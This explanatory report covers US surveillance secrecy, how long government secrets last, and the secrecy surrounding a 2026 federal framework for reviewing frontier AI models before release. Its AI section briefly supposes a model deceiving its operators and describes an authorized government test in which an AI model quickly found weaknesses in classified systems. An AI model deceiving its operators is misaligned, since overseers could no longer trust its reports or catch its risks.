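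Inspectors general from five agencies published a short account of STELLARWIND in 2009. The government released a redacted version of their full report in April 2015, after The New York Times sued for it.

| Program and starting date | First accurate report | Official confirmation | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK (1945) | 1975, after 30 years | 1975, after 30 years | 1975–76, after about 30 years |
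| MINARET (1960) | 1975, after 15 years | 1975, after 15 years | 1975–76, with some names in 2013, after 53 years |
| Warrantless wiretapping (2001) | December 2005, after 4 years | December 2005, after 4 years | 2015, after 13 years |
| Bulk phone records (2001) | May 2006, after almost 5 years | June 2013, after almost 12 years | 2013–15, after 12 to 14 years |

### Why overseers didn't warn the public

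Some members of Congress and judges knew about these programs long before the public did. The White House briefed a few congressional leaders on STELLARWIND but barred them from discussing it, even with their own staff. After a July 2003 briefing, Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he couldn't evaluate the program without help from staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it after the Times story.

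The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, but their colleagues can still punish them. The Intercept (2026) reported that in April 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned of "consequences" after Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, spoke about a secret court ruling.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could not warn the public either. Of its judges, only the presiding judge knew about STELLARWIND until late 2005. The court normally heard only the government's side, and it published almost nothing. Its 2007 ruling refusing to release earlier rulings on warrantless wiretapping was only its third public ruling in 29 years, according to the ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret*. The court approved the phone records program in 2006, but none of its judges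 wrote an opinion explaining how Section 215 allowed the program until August 2013, after Snowden's leak.

People could read Section 215, but the government's interpretation of it was secret. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn of the interpretation, but he couldn't describe it. Congress renewed the section that week. The administration had prepared a classified explanation for members to read before the vote, but the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to the whole House.

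Techdirt's *Why Was Court's Secret Interpretation Of The PATRIOT Act Ever Secret* asks why officials hid this interpretation if the law plainly allowed it, as they later said. They had one good reason, since explaining why all phone records were relevant would have revealed that the government was collecting them all. But the secrecy prevented voters from objecting to the legal theory while it was in use.

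Lawsuits also failed because of secrecy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a 2008 surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their calls. The evidence they would have needed was classified.

Two weeks later Wyden asked Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't tell the public. He had sent Clapper the question the day before and asked him afterwards to correct the record, but Clapper didn't do so until after the Snowden disclosures. Clapper then apologized and said he had misunderstood the question.

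### What the secret checks achieved

Officials stopped or limited some of the surveillance without public pressure. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA to stop giving his department information from the watch lists, because the Supreme Court had ruled against warrantless domestic wiretaps the year before. MINARET ended soon afterwards, about two years before the public heard of it.

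The best-known case is the Justice Department's revolt of March 2004. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office that advises the executive branch on the law, had concluded that the bulk collection of internet records had no adequate legal basis. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and James Comey, the deputy acting in his place, refused to approve the program. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but he refused too. President Bush renewed the program anyway, and Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. Bush backed down, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk that month.

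This early warning inside the government had limited effect. The surveillance court approved the internet collection four months later under a different law, and the rest of STELLARWIND had barely paused. The public heard the full story of the hospital visit in 2007, when Comey described it to the Senate.

The court sometimes restricted the NSA. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, only about a tenth of which met the required standard of suspicion. For about six months, the NSA had to get the court's approval for most searches. In October 2011 the court found another program partly unconstitutional because it collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA changed its methods and deleted the older data.

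The government fought to keep the 2011 ruling secret. In 2013 it told a judge that disclosure could do "exceptionally grave and serious damage" to national security (Kravets, *Surveillance Court's Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say*, 2013). The Justice Department was still resisting release that June (Mother Jones, *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance*, 2013). In August the government itself published most of the ruling. By then Snowden's documents had revealed much about the surveillance, so publication was less risky than it would have been in the spring. Even so, the government could have withheld the technical details and disclosed earlier that the court had found the NSA in violation of the Constitution.

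### What changed after 2013

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reviewed the phone records program and reported in January 2014. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The program had helped identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a terrorist group in Somalia, but the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A 3–2 majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The dissenters thought the government's interpretation was reasonable.

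The board's July 2014 report on Section 702, the 2008 law on collecting foreigners' messages, was much more favorable. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, the surveillance had first identified an unknown terrorist or plot. The difference suggests that the NSA had spent years defending the wrong program, and that the board wasn't simply hostile to surveillance.

In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it. The records stayed with the phone companies, which had to search them when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a particular query. The NSA had trouble making the new system work, deleted several years of records in 2018 and shut the program down in 2019.

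The law also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. It required the intelligence director to review every significant opinion for declassification and publish as much of it as practicable. A later federal ruling weakened this requirement, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the public has a constitutional right to the opinions, so the question remains unsettled, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*.

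The intelligence director also publishes yearly surveillance statistics, which show that the number of foreign targets under Section 702 grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. FBI searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The director's office called this 34% rise a slight increase.

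### The damage from the leaks

Intelligence officials say the Snowden leaks did serious harm. In January 2014 Clapper told the Senate they were the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. He said terrorists were studying the disclosures and changing how they communicated, and that foreign partners had become more wary. He later blamed Snowden for speeding up the spread of strong encryption by about seven years. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programs unrelated to Americans' privacy.

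Outsiders can't check most of this because the detailed damage assessments are classified. Officials have differed in tone. Michael Rogers, who became the NSA's director in 2014, said that some terrorist groups had changed their behavior but that he didn't think the sky was falling. Wider encryption also protects ordinary people from criminals and foreign spies.

The harm that officials describe comes from the whole collection of documents, including files on spying abroad, so it can't be used to measure the damage from the Verizon order alone. The oversight board had found little benefit from the phone records program, so exposing it probably did much less harm than the loss of methods that the NSA used against foreign governments.

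### Section 702 in 2026

Congress passed Section 702 partly to replace Bush's wiretapping program with a legal one. It lets the NSA obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The surveillance court approves the procedures once a year but doesn't rule on each target. The NSA also collects messages that Americans send to a target, and the FBI and other agencies can search for them without a warrant.

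The current dispute is over software filters. In August 2024, Justice Department staff discovered that the FBI had a tool for finding people who had been in contact with a target and reading their messages. The FBI didn't count these searches, record the reasons for them or get the approvals that a 2024 law required, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), an advocacy group's summary. The published count of searches for 2024 is therefore too low by an unknown amount. The court described the tool in an opinion of March 18, 2025. The government released the opinion on September 12, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. That was 178 days later, within the 180 days the law allows.

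On March 17, 2026, the court ruled again, finding that similar filters amounted to searches of Americans. It ordered agencies to rebuild them but approved another year of surveillance. The New York Times reported the main findings within about three weeks, using unclassified talking points from the administration, but the opinion itself was still secret in early December. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by WIRED, reports that the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

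The government has had several chances to release it:

- Cotton and the committee's top Democrat, Mark Warner, asked for its release within 15 days so that senators could debate the law with it in hand. Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* says the administration ignored their deadline of May 15.
- In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion on time.
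- The legal deadline passed on September 13, as Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported.
- In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6.

Members of Congress can read the ruling, whereas most members weren't told about STELLARWIND in its early years. In June, Wyden (2026) left a classified letter about the ruling for senators and their cleared staff. But voters can't judge the evidence that will inform their representatives' votes, and missing the publication deadline carries no obvious penalty.

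Section 702 expired on June 12, after two short extensions. Collection has continued because existing orders stay valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The court's approval lasts until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

Intelligence officials want Congress to restore the law before then. They say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure shows how much agencies use the surveillance, but not how much of the information they could get in other ways. It also doesn't settle whether they should need a warrant to search for an American's messages, since they could keep collecting from foreign targets even with that requirement.

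Supporters have discussed adding a renewal to the annual defense bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before the new Democratic majority takes over because he expects that majority to pass a "very different" law. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting them.

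Two other legal interpretations are still secret. Before the 2024 renewal, the court ruled that one type of company didn't have to assist with the surveillance, and Congress broadened the law to cover it. The government still hasn't named that type. A coalition letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) warns that the new wording could force landlords to give the government access to their tenants' internet systems.

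*Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a March 2026 speech in which Wyden described another classified matter involving Section 702. He said that it directly affects Americans' privacy, that he had asked several administrations to declassify it, and that people would be "stunned" by how long declassification took. He had used the same word about Section 215 in 2011, two years before Snowden's disclosures showed what he meant.

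## What ends a government secret, and how soon?

The surveillance programs described above stayed hidden for four to 30 years, and some radiation experiments for longer. We can compare them with three other cases: a CIA program that newspapers exposed within a year, a Soviet accident that the authorities denied for more than a decade, and a wartime project that the American government described to the public within days of revealing it.

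### Three more cases

The CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad in 2002 and tortured some of them. That December, The Washington Post reported that the agency was interrogating prisoners overseas under "stress and duress". President Bush confirmed the secret prisons in September 2006, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published a long summary of its investigation in December 2014. The first report could have protected most later prisoners, but the program continued until President Obama ended it in January 2009.

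On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Western newspapers reported an epidemic early in 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected a germ weapons program, but the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* from March 1980 shows that they disagreed about whether it was still active. Ryabkov and Revin (1991) concluded, in a note from the office of the Soviet state adviser on ecology, that the Defense Ministry had caused the outbreak. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted this, although another Russian official soon cast doubt on it.

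Outside scientists settled the question without the missing records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews and the government's list of the dead, compiled to compensate families. They worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day and placed 60 of them in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory. The wind blew along that zone on April 2 and rarely did so again that month.

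The false story about meat may have caused deaths. At least 27 of the people who died fell ill on April 12 or later, ten or more days after the release, according to dates that Meselson and colleagues collected. If the army had admitted the leak at once, doctors could have given them antibiotics before they had symptoms.

The Smyth Report shows how quickly a government can publish when it wants to. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, had the physicist Henry Smyth write an overview while the work was still secret. The government released it on August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report explained the basic science and described the factories, which also showed scientists what they could safely discuss. It left out how to build a bomb and did not mention that doctors had begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium.

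### How long each secret lasted

The numbers in parentheses are years from the start of the harm or program.

| Harm or program | Start | First accurate report | Official confirmation | Main records released | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb project | 1942 | 1945 (3) | 1945 (3) | 1945 (3), general account only | Official announcement |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1970s (25 or more) | 1986 (41) or 1993 (48) | 1994–95 (about 50) | Researchers, Congress, a journalist, a new administration |
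| Copying of telegrams (SHAMROCK) | 1945 | 1975 (30) | 1975 (30) | 1975–76 (about 30) | Congress and newspapers |
| Green Run | 1949 | 1986 (37) | 1986 (37) | By about 1995 (45) | Release of old reports under public pressure |
| NSA watch lists (MINARET) | 1960 | 1975 (15) | 1975 (15) | 1975–76 (15), some names in 2013 (53) | Congress, then an appeal |
| Near-explosion at Goldsboro | 1961 | 1962 (1) | 2013 (52) | 2013–21 (52 to 60) | A physicist's book, then requests |
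| Hydrogen bomb lost near Japan | 1965 | 1989 (23) | 1989 (23) | 1989 (23), in part | Journalists and Greenpeace |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release | 1979 | 1980 (under 1) | 1992 (13) | Hospital records seized | Newspapers, then a new government |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | 2005 (4) | 2005 (4) | 2015 (13) | A leak to journalists, then a lawsuit |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2006 (almost 5) | 2013 (almost 12) | 2013–15 (12 to 14) | Journalists, then a leaked document |
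| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | 2002 (under 1) | 2006 (4) | 2014 (12), summary only | Journalists, then Congress |

For the nine American harms, excluding the bomb project, the median lag was 15 years to the first accurate report and 23 years to official confirmation. Official confirmation of five came in the same year as the first accurate report. For the other four, confirmation came between about four and 51 years after that report.

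Documents and changes of government often helped to end official denials. The government confirmed the phone records program only after a newspaper published the leaked court order, and Energy Secretary O'Leary and President Yeltsin both acknowledged harms that had happened under earlier governments. But Bush confirmed the wiretapping without either a document or a change of government.

Automatic declassification did not first reveal any of these cases, but it could hardly have done so. The older American harms in the table were already public when the 25-year rule began in 1995, and the programs from 2001 became public long before their records were due for declassification.

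A fairer test looks at details that were still secret once the rule was in force. Parker Jones's memo on Goldsboro, which the rule didn't cover, came out through a FOIA request. The appeals panel released the watch-list names and the study of the 1983 war scare. None of these first came out through the rule, but it has opened many millions of other pages, and a historian could still find an unknown accident in them.

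The lags for programs that began after 2000 are much shorter, but this doesn't show that secrets now come out faster. A program that began in 2001 and became public by 2026 can have a lag of at most 25 years, while one that began in 1945 can have a lag of up to 81 years. A program from 2001 that stays hidden until 2040 can't be in the table yet. The table shows that long delays happen, and that an early newspaper story may not bring confirmation or end the harm. It can't show how long secrets last on average, because it includes only well-documented secrets that have ended.

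### Deep and shallow secrets

How a secret comes out depends partly on whether outsiders know it exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do with it. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had earlier drawn the same distinction for private disputes, such as those over contracts.

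Most government secrets fall between the two extremes. Pozen judges a secret's depth by how many people know about it, how varied they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. His main example is a hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency and a few White House officials. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would make the secret much shallower, because their job is to enforce the law and they might try to stop the plot. If the whole country learned of it just after the killing, it would be too late to influence the decision, so Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret.

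The answer also depends on how one describes the secret. Everyone knew in 2006 that the NSA spied on foreigners, but few people could have guessed that a court had approved the collection of nearly everyone's phone records. Pozen makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. Americans expected their government to develop new weapons during the war but had no reason to expect a nuclear one.

Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that requests work much better against shallow secrets, because requesters have to know roughly what to ask for. Eric Schlosser could ask for records about the Goldsboro crash, but the people whose telegrams the NSA copied did not know what to ask for.

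Pozen proposes publishing more about what kinds of secrets exist and who oversees them, without revealing their contents. That would give requesters and Congress a better idea of what to ask about, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an abuse. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a legal scholar at Seton Hall University, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. Senator Wyden's 2011 warning about the PATRIOT Act made that secret shallower, but Congress still renewed the law.

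### Why officials tolerate some leaks

The Espionage Act and other laws forbid many leaks of classified information, but by 2013 the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media, most of them under Obama. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial could reveal more secrets. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013) argues that senior officials also benefit from weak enforcement.

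White House staff often give reporters secret information anonymously, a practice Pozen calls planting. They may want to defend a drone strike, for example, without officially admitting that it happened. If prosecutors punished every unauthorized leak, readers could infer that any unpunished leak came from the White House, so tolerating some unauthorized leaks hides the planted ones. Many disclosures fall between planted and unauthorized, as when a senior official talks to a reporter without clear permission, and investigating them could embarrass the official's superiors.

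Pozen supports this with evidence that officials haven't used their powers. He asked agencies for records of disciplinary action against suspected media leakers, and the State, Energy and Treasury Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found none. An agency can discipline an employee without a public trial, so the difficulty of prosecution doesn't explain that result.

Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that the government tolerates leaks mainly by choice. Experienced observers can often identify a planted story by asking whom it helps, so letting real leakers go does little to disguise planted ones. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, sources would turn to foreign publishers, as Edward Snowden did. Sagar also thinks public distrust of secrecy makes a crackdown politically risky. His argument fits the most damaging leaks, which no president would want,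 while Pozen's better explains why agencies seldom discipline anyone for minor ones.

Even if Pozen is right, this tolerance gives limited protection to people who reveal hidden harm. He finds that senior officials have some freedom to use their judgment, while junior employees, who may see a problem first, are forbidden to disclose secrets. Still, the Justice Department never charged Thomas Tamm, the employee who told The New York Times about the warrantless wiretapping. Pozen interprets this as a signal that people who expose apparently illegal programs won't face prosecution. But the department did charge Snowden, so a potential source can't rely on that signal.

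### A formula for exposure

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as that the moon landing was faked, which would have required many people to stay silent. His model assumes that each insider has the same small chance of exposing the secret each year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak ends it.

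If *N* people know the secret and each has a yearly chance *p* of exposing it, the yearly rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When φ is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*. The chance that the secret is exposed by year *t* is then 1 − e^(−φ*t*). Grimes used his lowest estimate of *p*, 4.09 in a million, so that his model would err toward secrets lasting longer.

For a secret with 5,000 insiders, φ is about 0.0202, or roughly 2% a year. Over ten years the exponent is 0.202, and the chance of exposure is about 18%. The same calculation gives these results:

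| Insiders | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 39.7% |
| 30,000 | 43.9% | 68.5% | 94.4% |

On these figures, a secret with 1,000 insiders would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure, and one with 30,000 would take six years.

These results assume that the number of insiders stays constant. The original paper also tried to model insiders dying off, but a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that this model made the total chance of exposure fall over time. That is impossible, because a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk from each period as the number of insiders changes. The results for a constant number of insiders didn't change.

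### Why the formula can't predict much

Grimes got *p* from three scandals by assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure when it came out:

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

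The FBI estimate is about 60 times the lowest one. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 insiders would have a 66% chance of exposure within five years instead of 2%. Martin Robbins, a critic in the same online discussion, argued that nobody could derive a general rate from so few cases. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

The counts of insiders are also unreliable. The 30,000 figure is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably didn't know about the program. If only 3,000 did, the estimate of *p* would be about ten times higher. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, wasn't really a secret, because the researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

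Insiders also influence one another. Colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear of prosecution may all stay silent, and one person's disclosure can encourage others to speak. One administrator who can copy thousands of files is a bigger risk to a secret than a hundred clerks who each see one page. Even then, one leak may not end a secret. Ralph Lapp's account of Goldsboro went without official confirmation for decades.

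Another problem is that a leak to a foreign government can defeat the purpose of a secret without informing the public. The atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and if all of them counted as insiders, the formula would give a 70% chance of exposure within three years. The project stayed secret from the American public for about that long, partly because most workers didn't know what they were making. But several scientists told the Soviet Union about it.

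The most serious problem is that Grimes could use only scandals that had come out. If half of 100 equally large secret programs come out within six years, the yearly rate of exposure is about 11.6%. If only three do, it is about 0.5%. Someone who knows only about the exposed programs, and assumes that each had a 50% chance of exposure, would estimate 11.6% in both cases. Grimes accepted that this could make his rate too high. He thought his generous counts of insiders more than made up for it, but nobody can check that without knowing how many secrets never came out.

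Someone with full access could do better by listing every secret program that began in a given year and recording when, if ever, each became public. The Information Security Oversight Office can inspect most classified programs, but it doesn't appear to have published such a list.

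## What is already secret about advanced AI in the United States, and how much has come out?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers, and a voluntary framework for examining the strongest models before release. Agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House hasn't published it. Reporters described its main terms within days, while a FOIA lawsuit has produced almost nothing.

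### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian government networks 60 days to finish both tasks. The classified "benchmarking process" measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell the public anything.

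Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. The order places the 30 days before this limited release, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to twenty banks and power companies on October 1 and to sell it to everyone on November 1. The government could then have access from September 1, two months before the public.

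The order rules out any mandatory license or approval for new models, but the government soon used export controls, for the first time, to stop a company from offering a model. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the AI company Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework. Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, but companies might reasonably doubt that the review is fully voluntary.

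The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that deceives its operators or helps someone make a pathogen could stay below the threshold if it hacks poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find a risk.

The review could also give agencies time to explore a model's uses in attack as well as defense. The NSA sets the threshold and spies on foreign computers, so it may have a reason to keep a newly discovered ability secret. There is no public evidence that it has kept one secret.

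### Classified, or only withheld?

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers expected to see the framework's details because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

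The next day officials briefed invited companies, and the terms leaked almost immediately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It exempts open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, companies would have to restrict their employees' access to a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

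Some of these terms may change. Officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported.

The White House didn't explain at the time why it was keeping its AI framework secret. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, according to *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Meanwhile, officials had told companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

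The benchmark might need to be secret because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might help someone attack real systems. The case for secrecy is weaker for rules on who may use a model during the review or how the government picks trusted partners. Some of the companies that have to follow those rules already know them, and a rival company or a member of Congress could read them without learning how to attack real systems.

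On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own AI laws.

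The signers ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and some wanted publication for opposite reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the group called the framework a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and said it couldn't work if only those companies could read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed, fears too much regulation and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

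Members of both parties have also asked questions. On August 4, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues asked how officials judge whether a model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the public may have lost more from that order than from the framework going unpublished, because the framework describes how a review works, while the center's findings could show what a particular model can do.

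### The lawsuit for the framework

Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on August 7 to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury, and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws.

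The group wanted a fast answer. On August 17 the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to submit its request another way, and the other two agencies didn't acknowledge theirs within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) followed on September 1. The group also asked the judge to order the agencies, by September 30, to release the records or justify withholding them. Congress was debating whether to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which GOLD EAGLE depends on, and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards. Protect Democracy argued that winning the case later would not make up for the delay, because legislators would already have made those decisions.

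By September 15, the Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages with nearly all of the text blacked out. The pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

That day the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework and its legal basis, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE.

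On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
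| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Protect Democracy's lawyer had told Marcus that she expected a deal on a schedule for producing records. If the agreement covered only the schedule, the government could claim exemptions without breaking it.

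By citing Exemption 1, the government claimed that at least part of the framework was classified, although the White House official had suggested in August that it wasn't. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework later. If it was already classified on August 4, everyone at the company briefing should have had a clearance. The letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to but not the same as the wording for Top Secret.

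The other exemptions fit some records better than others. The government cited the 2015 cyber law for Exemption 3. That law protects information that companies share with the government, so it could apply to the messages about trusted partners, because the government said it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists. The law seems less likely to cover a framework that the government wrote itself. Exemption 5, which covers legal advice and deliberation, suits a draft order better than a finished framework, but the government also used it to claim a privilege for presidential communications.

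According to the index, the messages to companies began more than a month before the government finished the framework, so officials were already approving partners for early access. The messages also concerned "a covered model", which suggests that the government has treated at least one model as covered. The government cited only a draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final one, as the legal basis for both programs.

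No court appears to have ruled on the government's claims by early December. The agencies refused the request in twelve weeks, which is fast, since many requests for classified records take years. But the leak to Axios came four days after the date on the framework, and the public has learned far more from it than from the lawsuit.

### Senator Warner's warning

At a June 11 hearing, Warner argued that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours."

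Warner was describing an exercise in which the government tested its own defenses, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, but social media posts soon turned his statement into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that readers shouldn't take the statement literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not adding that caveat to his article.

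An unnamed American official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account. The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours. But this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The Standard's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* includes both this account and Warner's.

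A model can find a weakness in a system without breaking into it. The NSA hasn't published what it found, so outsiders can't tell how many systems Mythos entered, if any, or how much help it had from people. Warner also had a reason to choose the most alarming version, because he was arguing for mandatory testing. But in both accounts, the model quickly found weaknesses in systems that hold the government's secrets.

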